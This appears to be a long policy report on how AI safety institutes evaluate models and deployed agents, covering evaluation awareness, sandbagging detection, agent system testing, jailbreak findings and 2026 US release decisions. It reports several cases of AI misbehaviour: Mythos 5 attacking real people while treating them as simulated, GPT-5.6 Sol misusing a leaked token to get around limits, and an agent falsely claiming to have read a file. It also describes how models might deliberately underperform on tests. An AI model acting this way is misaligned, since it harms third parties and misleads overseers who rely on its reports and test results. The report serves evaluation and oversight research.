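Simulations protect outsiders, but a model may detect that it is in one. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names or too little ordinary traffic. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

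The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 10% of the rest. The testers would report a rate of 4.6%, less than half the 10% rate in real use. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that knows a network is simulated still needs the skill to break into it.

In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 made the opposite error and treated real people as part of a test. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes experiments that AISI published in October on why the model had behaved this way. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be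 harmful. The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. Sometimes the model labelled an attack harmful and carried it out anyway. Other times it misidentified the target as simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real person.

AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that let the model carry on with its task. Another possible explanation is that the model may have had some grounds for doubt, because a tester might also write that a target is real. But this would not explain why it went ahead after agreeing that an attack was harmful. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and said that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of this behaviour.

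These findings make it difficult to measure how often models recognise tests. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and a model that writes "this is a simulation" may be making an excuse. AISI's method of changing the evidence and checking whether the behaviour changes is therefore better than counting such remarks. Testers can also remove clues and base their scenarios on records of real use, although a more realistic scenario may be more dangerous if the agent can get out of it.

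### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because it has inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions, or because a developer trained it to look harmless. The second possibility matters to any institute that depends on developers to supply the models it tests.

Deliberate underperformance is easy to detect when it pushes a model's score well below chance. On 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 50 correct answers. A model that gets only 30 right is more than three standard errors below that, so it can probably identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Underperformance is harder to detect when a model imitates a weaker one by solving the easy questions and failing the hard ones. Testers with white-box access can look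 for signs of concealment in the model's internal activity or train it on a few solved examples. If its score then rises by much more than those examples could explain, it probably had the ability already.

Nobody can tell from test scores alone how common sandbagging is, since successful sandbagging looks the same as inability. Researchers can instead study models whose hidden abilities they know about. In an auditing game, one team prepares models that underperform and another team tries to identify them. AISI used such a game in 2025 to evaluate ten detection methods. A method that fails in the game is unlikely to be reliable in practice, but one that succeeds may still miss a model that hides its abilities in a way the first team did not think of.

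### What a finding of "no dangerous capability" is worth

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but failing one doesn't establish an upper bound, because a different prompt, a larger budget or a more compliant model might have succeeded. The paper adds that it is unclear how far an ability in one setting carries over to another.

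The paper describes a completed task as conclusive evidence of the ability, but cheating makes even this lower bound less reliable. A model that found the answer online has shown only that it can search. Someone has to read the transcript to interpret either a success or a failure.

A test result can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that their test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. If weak elicitation or sandbagging cuts that detection rate to 50%, the chance falls only to about 18%. Officials might approve a release in the first case and ask for more tests in the second. It is hard to estimate how often a test would detect the ability, and auditing games are one of the few ways to do so.

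In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities, as part of a broader safety case. Such an argument is strongest when a model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, despite a large budget and a serious effort to bring out its abilities. A somewhat better prompt is then unlikely to make it succeed at the dangerous task. Sandbagging is the main exception, because a model that hides an ability can fail easy tasks as well as hard ones.

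Even a sound negative finding applies only to the model and conditions the institute tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later the same year, solved it in every run it completed.

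## How institutes test whole systems in use

A model's benchmark score doesn't cover the problems that can arise when people use the whole system. For example, an airline's AI agent that changes flights can search a booking database, apply a refund policy and charge cards. The database may be out of date, or a filter may block a harmless question. Customers may also behave in ways the test questions didn't cover, and some will argue until they get a refund the airline doesn't owe them.

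Connecting a model to existing data and processes also adds points of failure, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. If changing a flight takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete only about 82% of changes without an error, assuming the errors are independent. The report adds that a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service chatbot.

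The Korean and Singaporean institutes measured how much the test set-up affects results. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), each institute ran the same three models through the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, ten times each, in its own test environment. The strongest model did everything right, including its handling of sensitive data, in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding. Each figure describes the model in one particular set-up, and a company that built its own agent on the same model would probably get a different score.

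### The Singaporean guidance

In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, its answer to the question it had raised in the Network. The paper adapts a testing kit from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and is meant for both outside and in-house evaluators.

Evaluators start with the risks, because the same weakness does different damage in different products. A general-purpose model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made. The institute suggests listing what the system can do, how each ability could fail, what the safeguards miss, and what would happen if they broke down. The answers determine how much testing the system needs.

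The next step is to build a realistic environment. Evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but isolate it so that a test doesn't send a real email or cancel a real ticket. In earlier joint tests, the institutes had noticed that agents tended to treat a scenario as artificial when it contained email addresses like bob@example.com. For the Korean and Singaporean exercise, they therefore used more believable data and copied the interfaces of real email, calendar and database tools. They also had another language model play the user. This made the conversations more lifelike, but the simulated user sometimes invented details and misled the agent, so evaluators have to read its side of the conversation too.

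Test data should match the system's purpose. For software that writes medical notes, the institute recommends summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, not multiple-choice questions. It advises evaluators to first identify the topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty, then choose cases from each category. The cases should include vague requests, hostile users and different ways of phrasing a question.

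Evaluators then measure both the outcome and how the system reached it. For an agent, outcome measures include accuracy and the rate of data leaks, and process measures include whether it used its tools correctly and how much of the task it completed. Evaluators should also check whether the agent did what it said it did. If a company has prescribed an exact sequence of steps, evaluators can compare the agent's steps with it. For an agent that has more freedom to choose its steps, this comparison would penalise harmless detours, so the institute prefers to check milestones, such as whether the right file changed.

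Setting a pass mark is hard when every system is different. The institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop. Retests should use new cases, since developers may have fixed only the ones that failed. Even after 100 independent tests without an unacceptable failure, the true failure rate could be almost 3%, or nearly 300 failures a day at an airline that makes 10,000 changes a day. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

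### Why the steps need a score

Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to move her from Tuesday's flight to Thursday's, and the agent leaves this record:

| Step | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the customer's booking | Correct |
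| 2 | Cancelled her Tuesday ticket | Serious mistake, because it had not yet secured a seat on Thursday |
| 3 | Searched Thursday's flights and found one seat left | Correct |
| 4 | Booked that seat at the right price | Correct |
| 5 | Told her it had kept her old seat until the new one was confirmed | False |

A check of the database at the end shows one valid ticket with the right name, date and price, so the agent passes. But if Thursday's flight had been full, the customer would have had no ticket. If such flights are full 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test runs would include a full flight, and the agent could pass all 20. A tester who reads the agent's steps can spot the mistake in a single run.

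Scoring an agent by its share of correct steps can hide a serious error. This agent got three out of five steps right, or 60%, the same score as an agent that made two trivial errors. The tester should therefore fail any run in which the agent cancels a ticket before securing the new seat. This is better than requiring a fixed order of steps, which would also penalize an agent for harmlessly searching for flights before opening the booking.

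In tests, AI systems often make mistakes even when they get the correct result. In Singapore's tests, the strongest model completed the task correctly in 64 of 109 valid runs, but in 21 of those 64 it failed at least one condition on handling sensitive data. Some of these 21 failures may be false alarms, because the language model that graded the runs sometimes counted merely looking at sensitive data as a leak. In a sample of runs, human reviewers disagreed with 18% of its safety verdicts but only 6% of its correctness verdicts.

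One agent in the exercise could not open the file containing the company's data-sharing policy. It claimed to have read the file, then made up a policy and followed it. If the invented rules had happened to resemble the real ones, a check of the outcome would have found nothing wrong.

The institutes made their conditions as factual as possible. For example, they asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". They marked a safety condition as not applicable if the agent never got far enough to break it. The Korean results for the two weaker models show why both safety and correctness scores are necessary. Each model met about 60% of the safety conditions that applied, but one met 59% of the correctness conditions and the other only 7%. For the less capable model, 82% of the safety conditions never applied, so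 its safety score is very weak evidence of how it would behave if it could do the job.

The logs can reveal faults in the test as well as in the agent. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including AISI staff, studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used language models to search the logs and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including policies that contradicted the answer key, unclear instructions to the simulated customer and database errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

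These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 discarded tasks. Such a low score is expected if the tasks were nearly impossible, but the researchers also began their search for faults with tasks that almost every agent failed. Discarding a task because it is hard would also raise the score, so the result depends heavily on the manual check.

They then looked at 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that relied on the benchmark score alone could have chosen GPT-4 Turbo and lost money as a result.

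Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that better benchmarks would make reading logs unnecessary. In the flight example, a tester could add more full flights and catch the mistake from the outcome, but this works only for mistakes the tester anticipated, and agents keep making new ones. A more practical objection is that long logs are expensive to read and that the language models reading them make errors. The researchers reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. This is plausible for a clear event such as a cancelled ticket, but the 18% disagreement in Singapore suggests that judgements about privacy are harder.

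*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which the Singaporean institute recommends, starts by having analysts define the purpose of their search. An analyst looking for signs of a deleted database needs a different search from one who wants to know why an agent is slow. For rare and serious mistakes, the paper recommends a search that misses as little as possible, because people can quickly dismiss a few false alarms.

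### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

On 7 August 2026 NIST opened AI 200-2, a draft on assessing whole applications, for comment until 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments of anything from a simple statistical model to an agent, whereas AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

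NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools, which testers use to collect data, and Blocks, which organise the data around the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The UMBC notice *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". NIST illustrates the method with a sample TEVV-Athlon. The airline's agent can also illustrate it, using the four stages that Marks (2026) lists in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

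**Articulate and organize.** The airline decides what it needs to know, which might include whether the agent can change tickets without an employee approving each change.

**Define and construct.** It then chooses what to measure and how. Its Blocks could be correct bookings, unauthorised actions and honest reports to customers. Its Events could be 500 simulated conversations and a two-week trial in which employees approve every change. Its Tools could include a program that compares the database with each request, a log search for early cancellations and a customer questionnaire. One Event can supply data for several Blocks, as the 500 conversations would for all three.

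**Apply and measure.** The airline runs the Events and collects the data. Suppose the agent ends with the right booking in 490 of the 500 conversations, but the log search shows that it cancelled the old ticket too early in 30 of them.

In the final step, **synthesize and interrogate**, the airline interprets the results in light of its original question. Even with a 98% success rate, a 6% rate of early cancellations would be a reason to keep requiring an employee's approval for cancellations while letting the agent handle seat changes alone. The airline would also record what it had not tested, such as group bookings.

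According to Marks, a risk consultant, the draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. NIST therefore recommends combining several methods and testing under real conditions. It had already combined methods in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, where it brought together different kinds of test data in what it called measurement trees (NIST, 2025).

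Marks regards the lack of a standard list of tests as a strength, because organisations can get very good at completing assessments without learning much about the risk. This is a fair point about a company testing its own system, but it is less convincing for a buyer. If two suppliers each design their own TEVV-Athlon, each can choose the Blocks on which its product does well, and the buyer cannot compare the results. The Singaporean institute lists comparability between system tests among the open problems and calls for shared reporting standards. A buyer could avoid much of this problem by designing one assessment and applying it to every supplier.

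### Testing before the US government buys

The US government is in a good position to test whole AI systems in use because one agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), arranges purchases for many others. GSA runs USAi, a platform launched in August 2025 where federal agencies can try AI models before buying them. On 18 March 2026 the American centre signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support testing on the platform.

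According to GSA, the centre agreed to help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test systems by hand in real federal workflows. The two bodies also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they would create tools for agencies to measure a system's performance after they had started using it.

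Neither body appears to have published any of this by early December 2026. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that, when the agreement was announced, a GSA spokesman did not respond to questions about how the agency currently tested models, what the scoring criteria would be or whether it would publish the results. The centre may have advised GSA privately, but outsiders can't tell whether such advice improved any purchase.

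In May, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described a USAi dashboard where agencies can rerun evaluations, see how a model performs in certain uses and check how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't. FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that GSA had not told agencies how often to repeat the tests. Whitman said general guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood an agency's exact use. It is unclear whether the centre had any part in the dashboard.

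GSA began charging for USAi in September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, argued that GSA saves other agencies months by handling acquisition and testing for them. Central testing makes sense for whatever all agencies share, such as the model and the platform's security. But a benefits office that connects the model to its own claims database still needs to run its own tests, because central testing cannot show what happens in that setup.

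GSA has also written testing into its contracts, separately from the agreement with the centre. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a clause effective from 19 October gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause gives the government leverage that the centre lacks, because a supplier must accept the tests to get the contract. But automated assessments of the model are a poor substitute for observing the whole system in use, and a contract for one product gives the government no right to examine a supplier's unreleased models.

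The clause also requires a contractor to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse. An agency could repeat its pre-purchase tests when it receives such a notice. It will also have to track its own changes, because a new database or tool can alter the system's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

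## What developers and governments do with a finding

An AI safety institute's findings have an effect only if somebody else acts on them, because the institute, unlike a government agency that tests a product before buying it, has no purchase to refuse. It can report a weakness privately to the developer, advise ministers and security agencies, or publish its findings, and it often does more than one of these for the same model.

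### Private reports to developers

The best-documented findings concern jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for a class of harmful requests. AISI found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

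The security vendor Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. By Penligent's account, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the company's general procedure, which is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, but outside experts were still needed.

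Fixing a jailbreak is useful, but the fix stops one attack and may do little against a variant. The effort testers need to find the next jailbreak is therefore a better sign of progress than the fix itself.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release testing with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities", a figure from the 2026 annual report of AISI's former parent department. This counts the vulnerabilities found and doesn't measure how much safer the models became. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how serious each vulnerability was and whether its fix kept working.

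There is less public evidence about the American centre's findings. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models do not credit it with finding any vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had separate sections on the centre's biology and cyber evaluations, so the public was still learning about its work through a developer shortly before the White House intervened.

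Developers sometimes publish unflattering findings themselves. After AISI's incident in July, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, OpenAI described the two actions that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and tried to get around limits on accounts and requests. OpenAI also pointed out that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI had said this too, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in mentioning it.

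### Advice to ministers and security agencies

Private advice is the hardest route to follow from outside. In Britain, the clearest results are in cyber defence. AISI has worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier models to stay ahead of attackers, and the NCSC helped companies interpret the results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Decisions that British ministers took because of a particular test are much harder to identify.

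In the United States, the centre passes findings to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, its group of national security experts. The executive order of 2 June 2026 added another possible route by telling the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and willing companies. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. For example, if a model found an unknown flaw in a hospital's software during a test, the clearinghouse could get it fixed even if nobody changed the model.

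### The American decisions of June and July 2026

Less than two weeks before signing that order, President Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme for reviewing models with advanced cyber skills before release. Officials could share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order did not provide for publishing them.

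The following week, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into practice. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre kept testing internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluations, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work the centre already did. It would also have been reasonable to ask for a pause until the new rules were ready, and Cairncross could have had both motives. According to the article, White House officials had also told the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the order was finished, which helps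 explain why it disappeared from the web.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

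The trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. Anthropic was defending its product, but other researchers could check this claim.

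In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but this did not prevent the restrictions.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

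Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the centre's tests gave little support for imposing the restrictions. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of the centre's conclusions, from a time when the centre was under instructions not to publish.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 next, on 26 June, to only about 20 companies at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shared the participants' names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved them. Sam Altman's reaction fits Axios' account better. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in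 CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after more testing and meetings. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the centre had done this testing and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a green light, because "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Both statements may be legally correct, since Fable 5 was under export controls and GPT-5.6 was not. The practical difference for the companies was smaller, because both waited for officials before offering their models widely.

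The centre probably ran the tests while other people made the decisions, which would explain why accounts of its role appear to conflict. Transformer describes it as only "peripherally involved" in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whereas the source quoted by Axios says it did all the testing of GPT-5.6. Its director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials after the White House's first response to Mythos, so its findings reached people involved in the dispute. No account of the events identifies a finding from the centre that changed what those people did.

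### Whether a test has ever stopped a release

There is very little evidence that an institute's test result has stopped or delayed the release of a model, and no developer or government appears to have said publicly that one did. Fable and Mythos were already on the market when the government acted on a finding from Amazon rather than an institute.

GPT-5.6 is the closest case. OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad result could have delayed that launch further. But the government had asked for the limited release before the testing was finished, and the broad launch came only 13 days after the limited one. OpenAI had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, though less severely.

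The public record may understate the effect of testing, because a developer that delays a launch by a week to repair a safeguard has no reason to announce it. The repairs to GPT-5.6 before its release must have taken some time. But OpenAI launched both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in them. A supporter of the system would say that AISI found the weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them and the public got a safer model, while a sceptic would ask whether any finding could have kept the model off the market.

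### Published assessments of Chinese models

The American centre has been most willing to publish its results on Chinese models. These usually have public weights, so the centre has no confidential access to lose by publishing. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it described the model as the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

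The centre compares models by combining their results on many tasks into one score, using a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one would solve it about 91% of the time. The centre also plots the leading American models' scores against their release dates, so readers can see when an American model with a score similar to another model's was released.

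The halt was short for Chinese models. On 17 July, about five weeks after the instruction to stop, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI followed with an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, this time together with AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that require a model to turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models achieved in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

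On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%, but the one success shows that the model can do it. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment came out four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little warning. There is no sign that the assessment led Moonshot to change the model or its plans.

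These assessments are useful to companies choosing a model, but the selection is lopsided. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but in early June NIST's list of its publications included only two pre-release tests of American models, both joint exercises with AISI from 2024. CAISI, whose duties include promoting American interests, has therefore mostly published on its country's competitors. AISI's work is a helpful check. AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, which agrees well with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. AISI also publishes evaluations of named American models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

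Publication in the US has only partly resumed. The Kimi K3 assessment, updated on 12 August, seems to be the centre's most recent. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work has come out through a partner, Scale, which released the DualChem benchmark in October along with results for about 30 frontier models on its 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

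### How much to publish

The most persuasive reason for keeping findings secret is that some would help an attacker. A working jailbreak or a set of questions about nerve agents would, but a score is much less useful. For example, knowing that Kimi K3 reached step 17 teaches a criminal almost nothing about how to attack a network.

Computer security has an established compromise, in which researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. In 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that, although a software patch can remove a flaw for good, Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An institute that waited for a complete solution might never publish, so a fixed waiting period seems better.

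Keeping developers' trust is a more serious concern for institutes that depend on voluntary access, because a developer that expects bad publicity may decline the next test. The British experience so far is somewhat encouraging, since AISI publicly described the weakness in GPT-5.5 and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. But this is only one developer, and OpenAI may have had a say in what AISI published.

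Officials may also give franker advice in private. An evaluator might soften a report knowing that it will affect a company's reputation or relations with another country. But private advice is easier to ignore or misrepresent. In the Fable case, ministers could read the centre's findings but the public could not, so outsiders could not judge whether the restrictions had a sound technical basis. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions like these "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Even a one-page summary from the centre that didn't describe the jailbreak would have helped.

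The Canadian institute proposes selective disclosure, which means being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details. This would allow such a summary. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadians want this openness so that others can trust a result and compare it with their own, and the details to withhold include biological, chemical and cyber datasets and insights from jailbreaks. The Kimi K3 assessment comes close to this standard, since it gives the benchmark, the number of attempts, the token limit and the ways the simulated network was easier than a real one, but contains no working attack.

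Selective disclosure lets the evaluator, or the government above it, decide what is sensitive, so officials could also withhold results that are merely embarrassing. An institute could limit this by listing every evaluation it completes, with the model, the date and a reason for withholding any result, so that readers would at least know which results were missing. It could list evaluations of unreleased models after launch.

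## How test results become thresholds and standards

Officials can decide how to respond to each finding when it arrives, as the US government did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, or they can agree in advance which result will lead to which action. An advance rule lets developers plan and is harder to relax for a favoured company. But it needs a numerical threshold, which may be poorly chosen, easy to game, or out of date by the time a committee approves it.

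### From a score to a requirement

Whoever writes a rule based on test results has to choose the quantity to measure, the threshold, the margin for error and the action that follows. A government that worries about models taking over company networks without human help could measure the share of runs in which a model takes over a simulated network. It could set the threshold at 5% and require any developer whose model might exceed it to strengthen safeguards before release.

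The effect of statistical uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model's success rate is above 5%, ten runs without a success favor the developer, even though the true rate could be as high as 26%. If the developer must show that the rate is below 5%, it needs 59 runs without a success to do so with 95% confidence. A model that succeeds exactly 5% of the time fails n independent runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

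This rule is harsh on fairly safe models, because a model that succeeds in only 1% of runs still has a 45% chance of at least one success in 59. A longer test that allows a few successes reduces the problem:

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

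GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000 and 181 runs about $30,000. A company about to launch a frontier model can afford the 181-run test. The rule should also limit retries. A developer with a model at exactly 5% would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries if it could repeat the 59-run test after every failure.

A 5% threshold may be too high. A criminal who can make 20 independent attempts at that rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance over 20 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to stay under about 0.26%, and a developer would need almost 1,170 runs without a success to show this. It would be more practical to measure how many steps of an attack a model completes. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, officials could require action once a model reaches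 step 16 on average. This would warn them before any model could reliably finish the attack. Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, would have crossed that threshold.

This arithmetic doesn't correct for weak elicitation. The 59 failures support a claim only about one model with a particular set of tools, instructions and token cap. With a cap of 10 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed to solve Zero Energy in all 59 runs and so passed the test, although it solved the network in all 12 of its actual runs. A requirement therefore has to specify how hard testers must try and when they must repeat the test with better tools.

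### The thresholds companies use now

Before AISI existed, the British government was already promoting thresholds set in advance. DSIT's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes an October 2023 government paper under which developers would announce the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow or pause their work. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. Nine of these included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

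Most of these thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

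A description like this relates more directly to the harm than a success rate does, but the company still has to decide whether a score amounts to "meaningful" help. In AISI's study of viral recovery, novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. People could reasonably disagree about whether this crosses OpenAI's line, especially if few novices succeeded in either group. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy as more flexible while the science is still developing, whereas METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A fixed score is easier for outsiders to check, but also easier for developers to train towards. It probably works best as a trigger for closer examination, with people making the final judgement.

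Under a Safety and Security Framework described in a METR document (2025), the developer compares its test results with risk tiers, adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are, and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Such rules can delay a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI wrote those standards and can change them. All twelve policies that METR studied include a procedure for updates.

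### Safety cases

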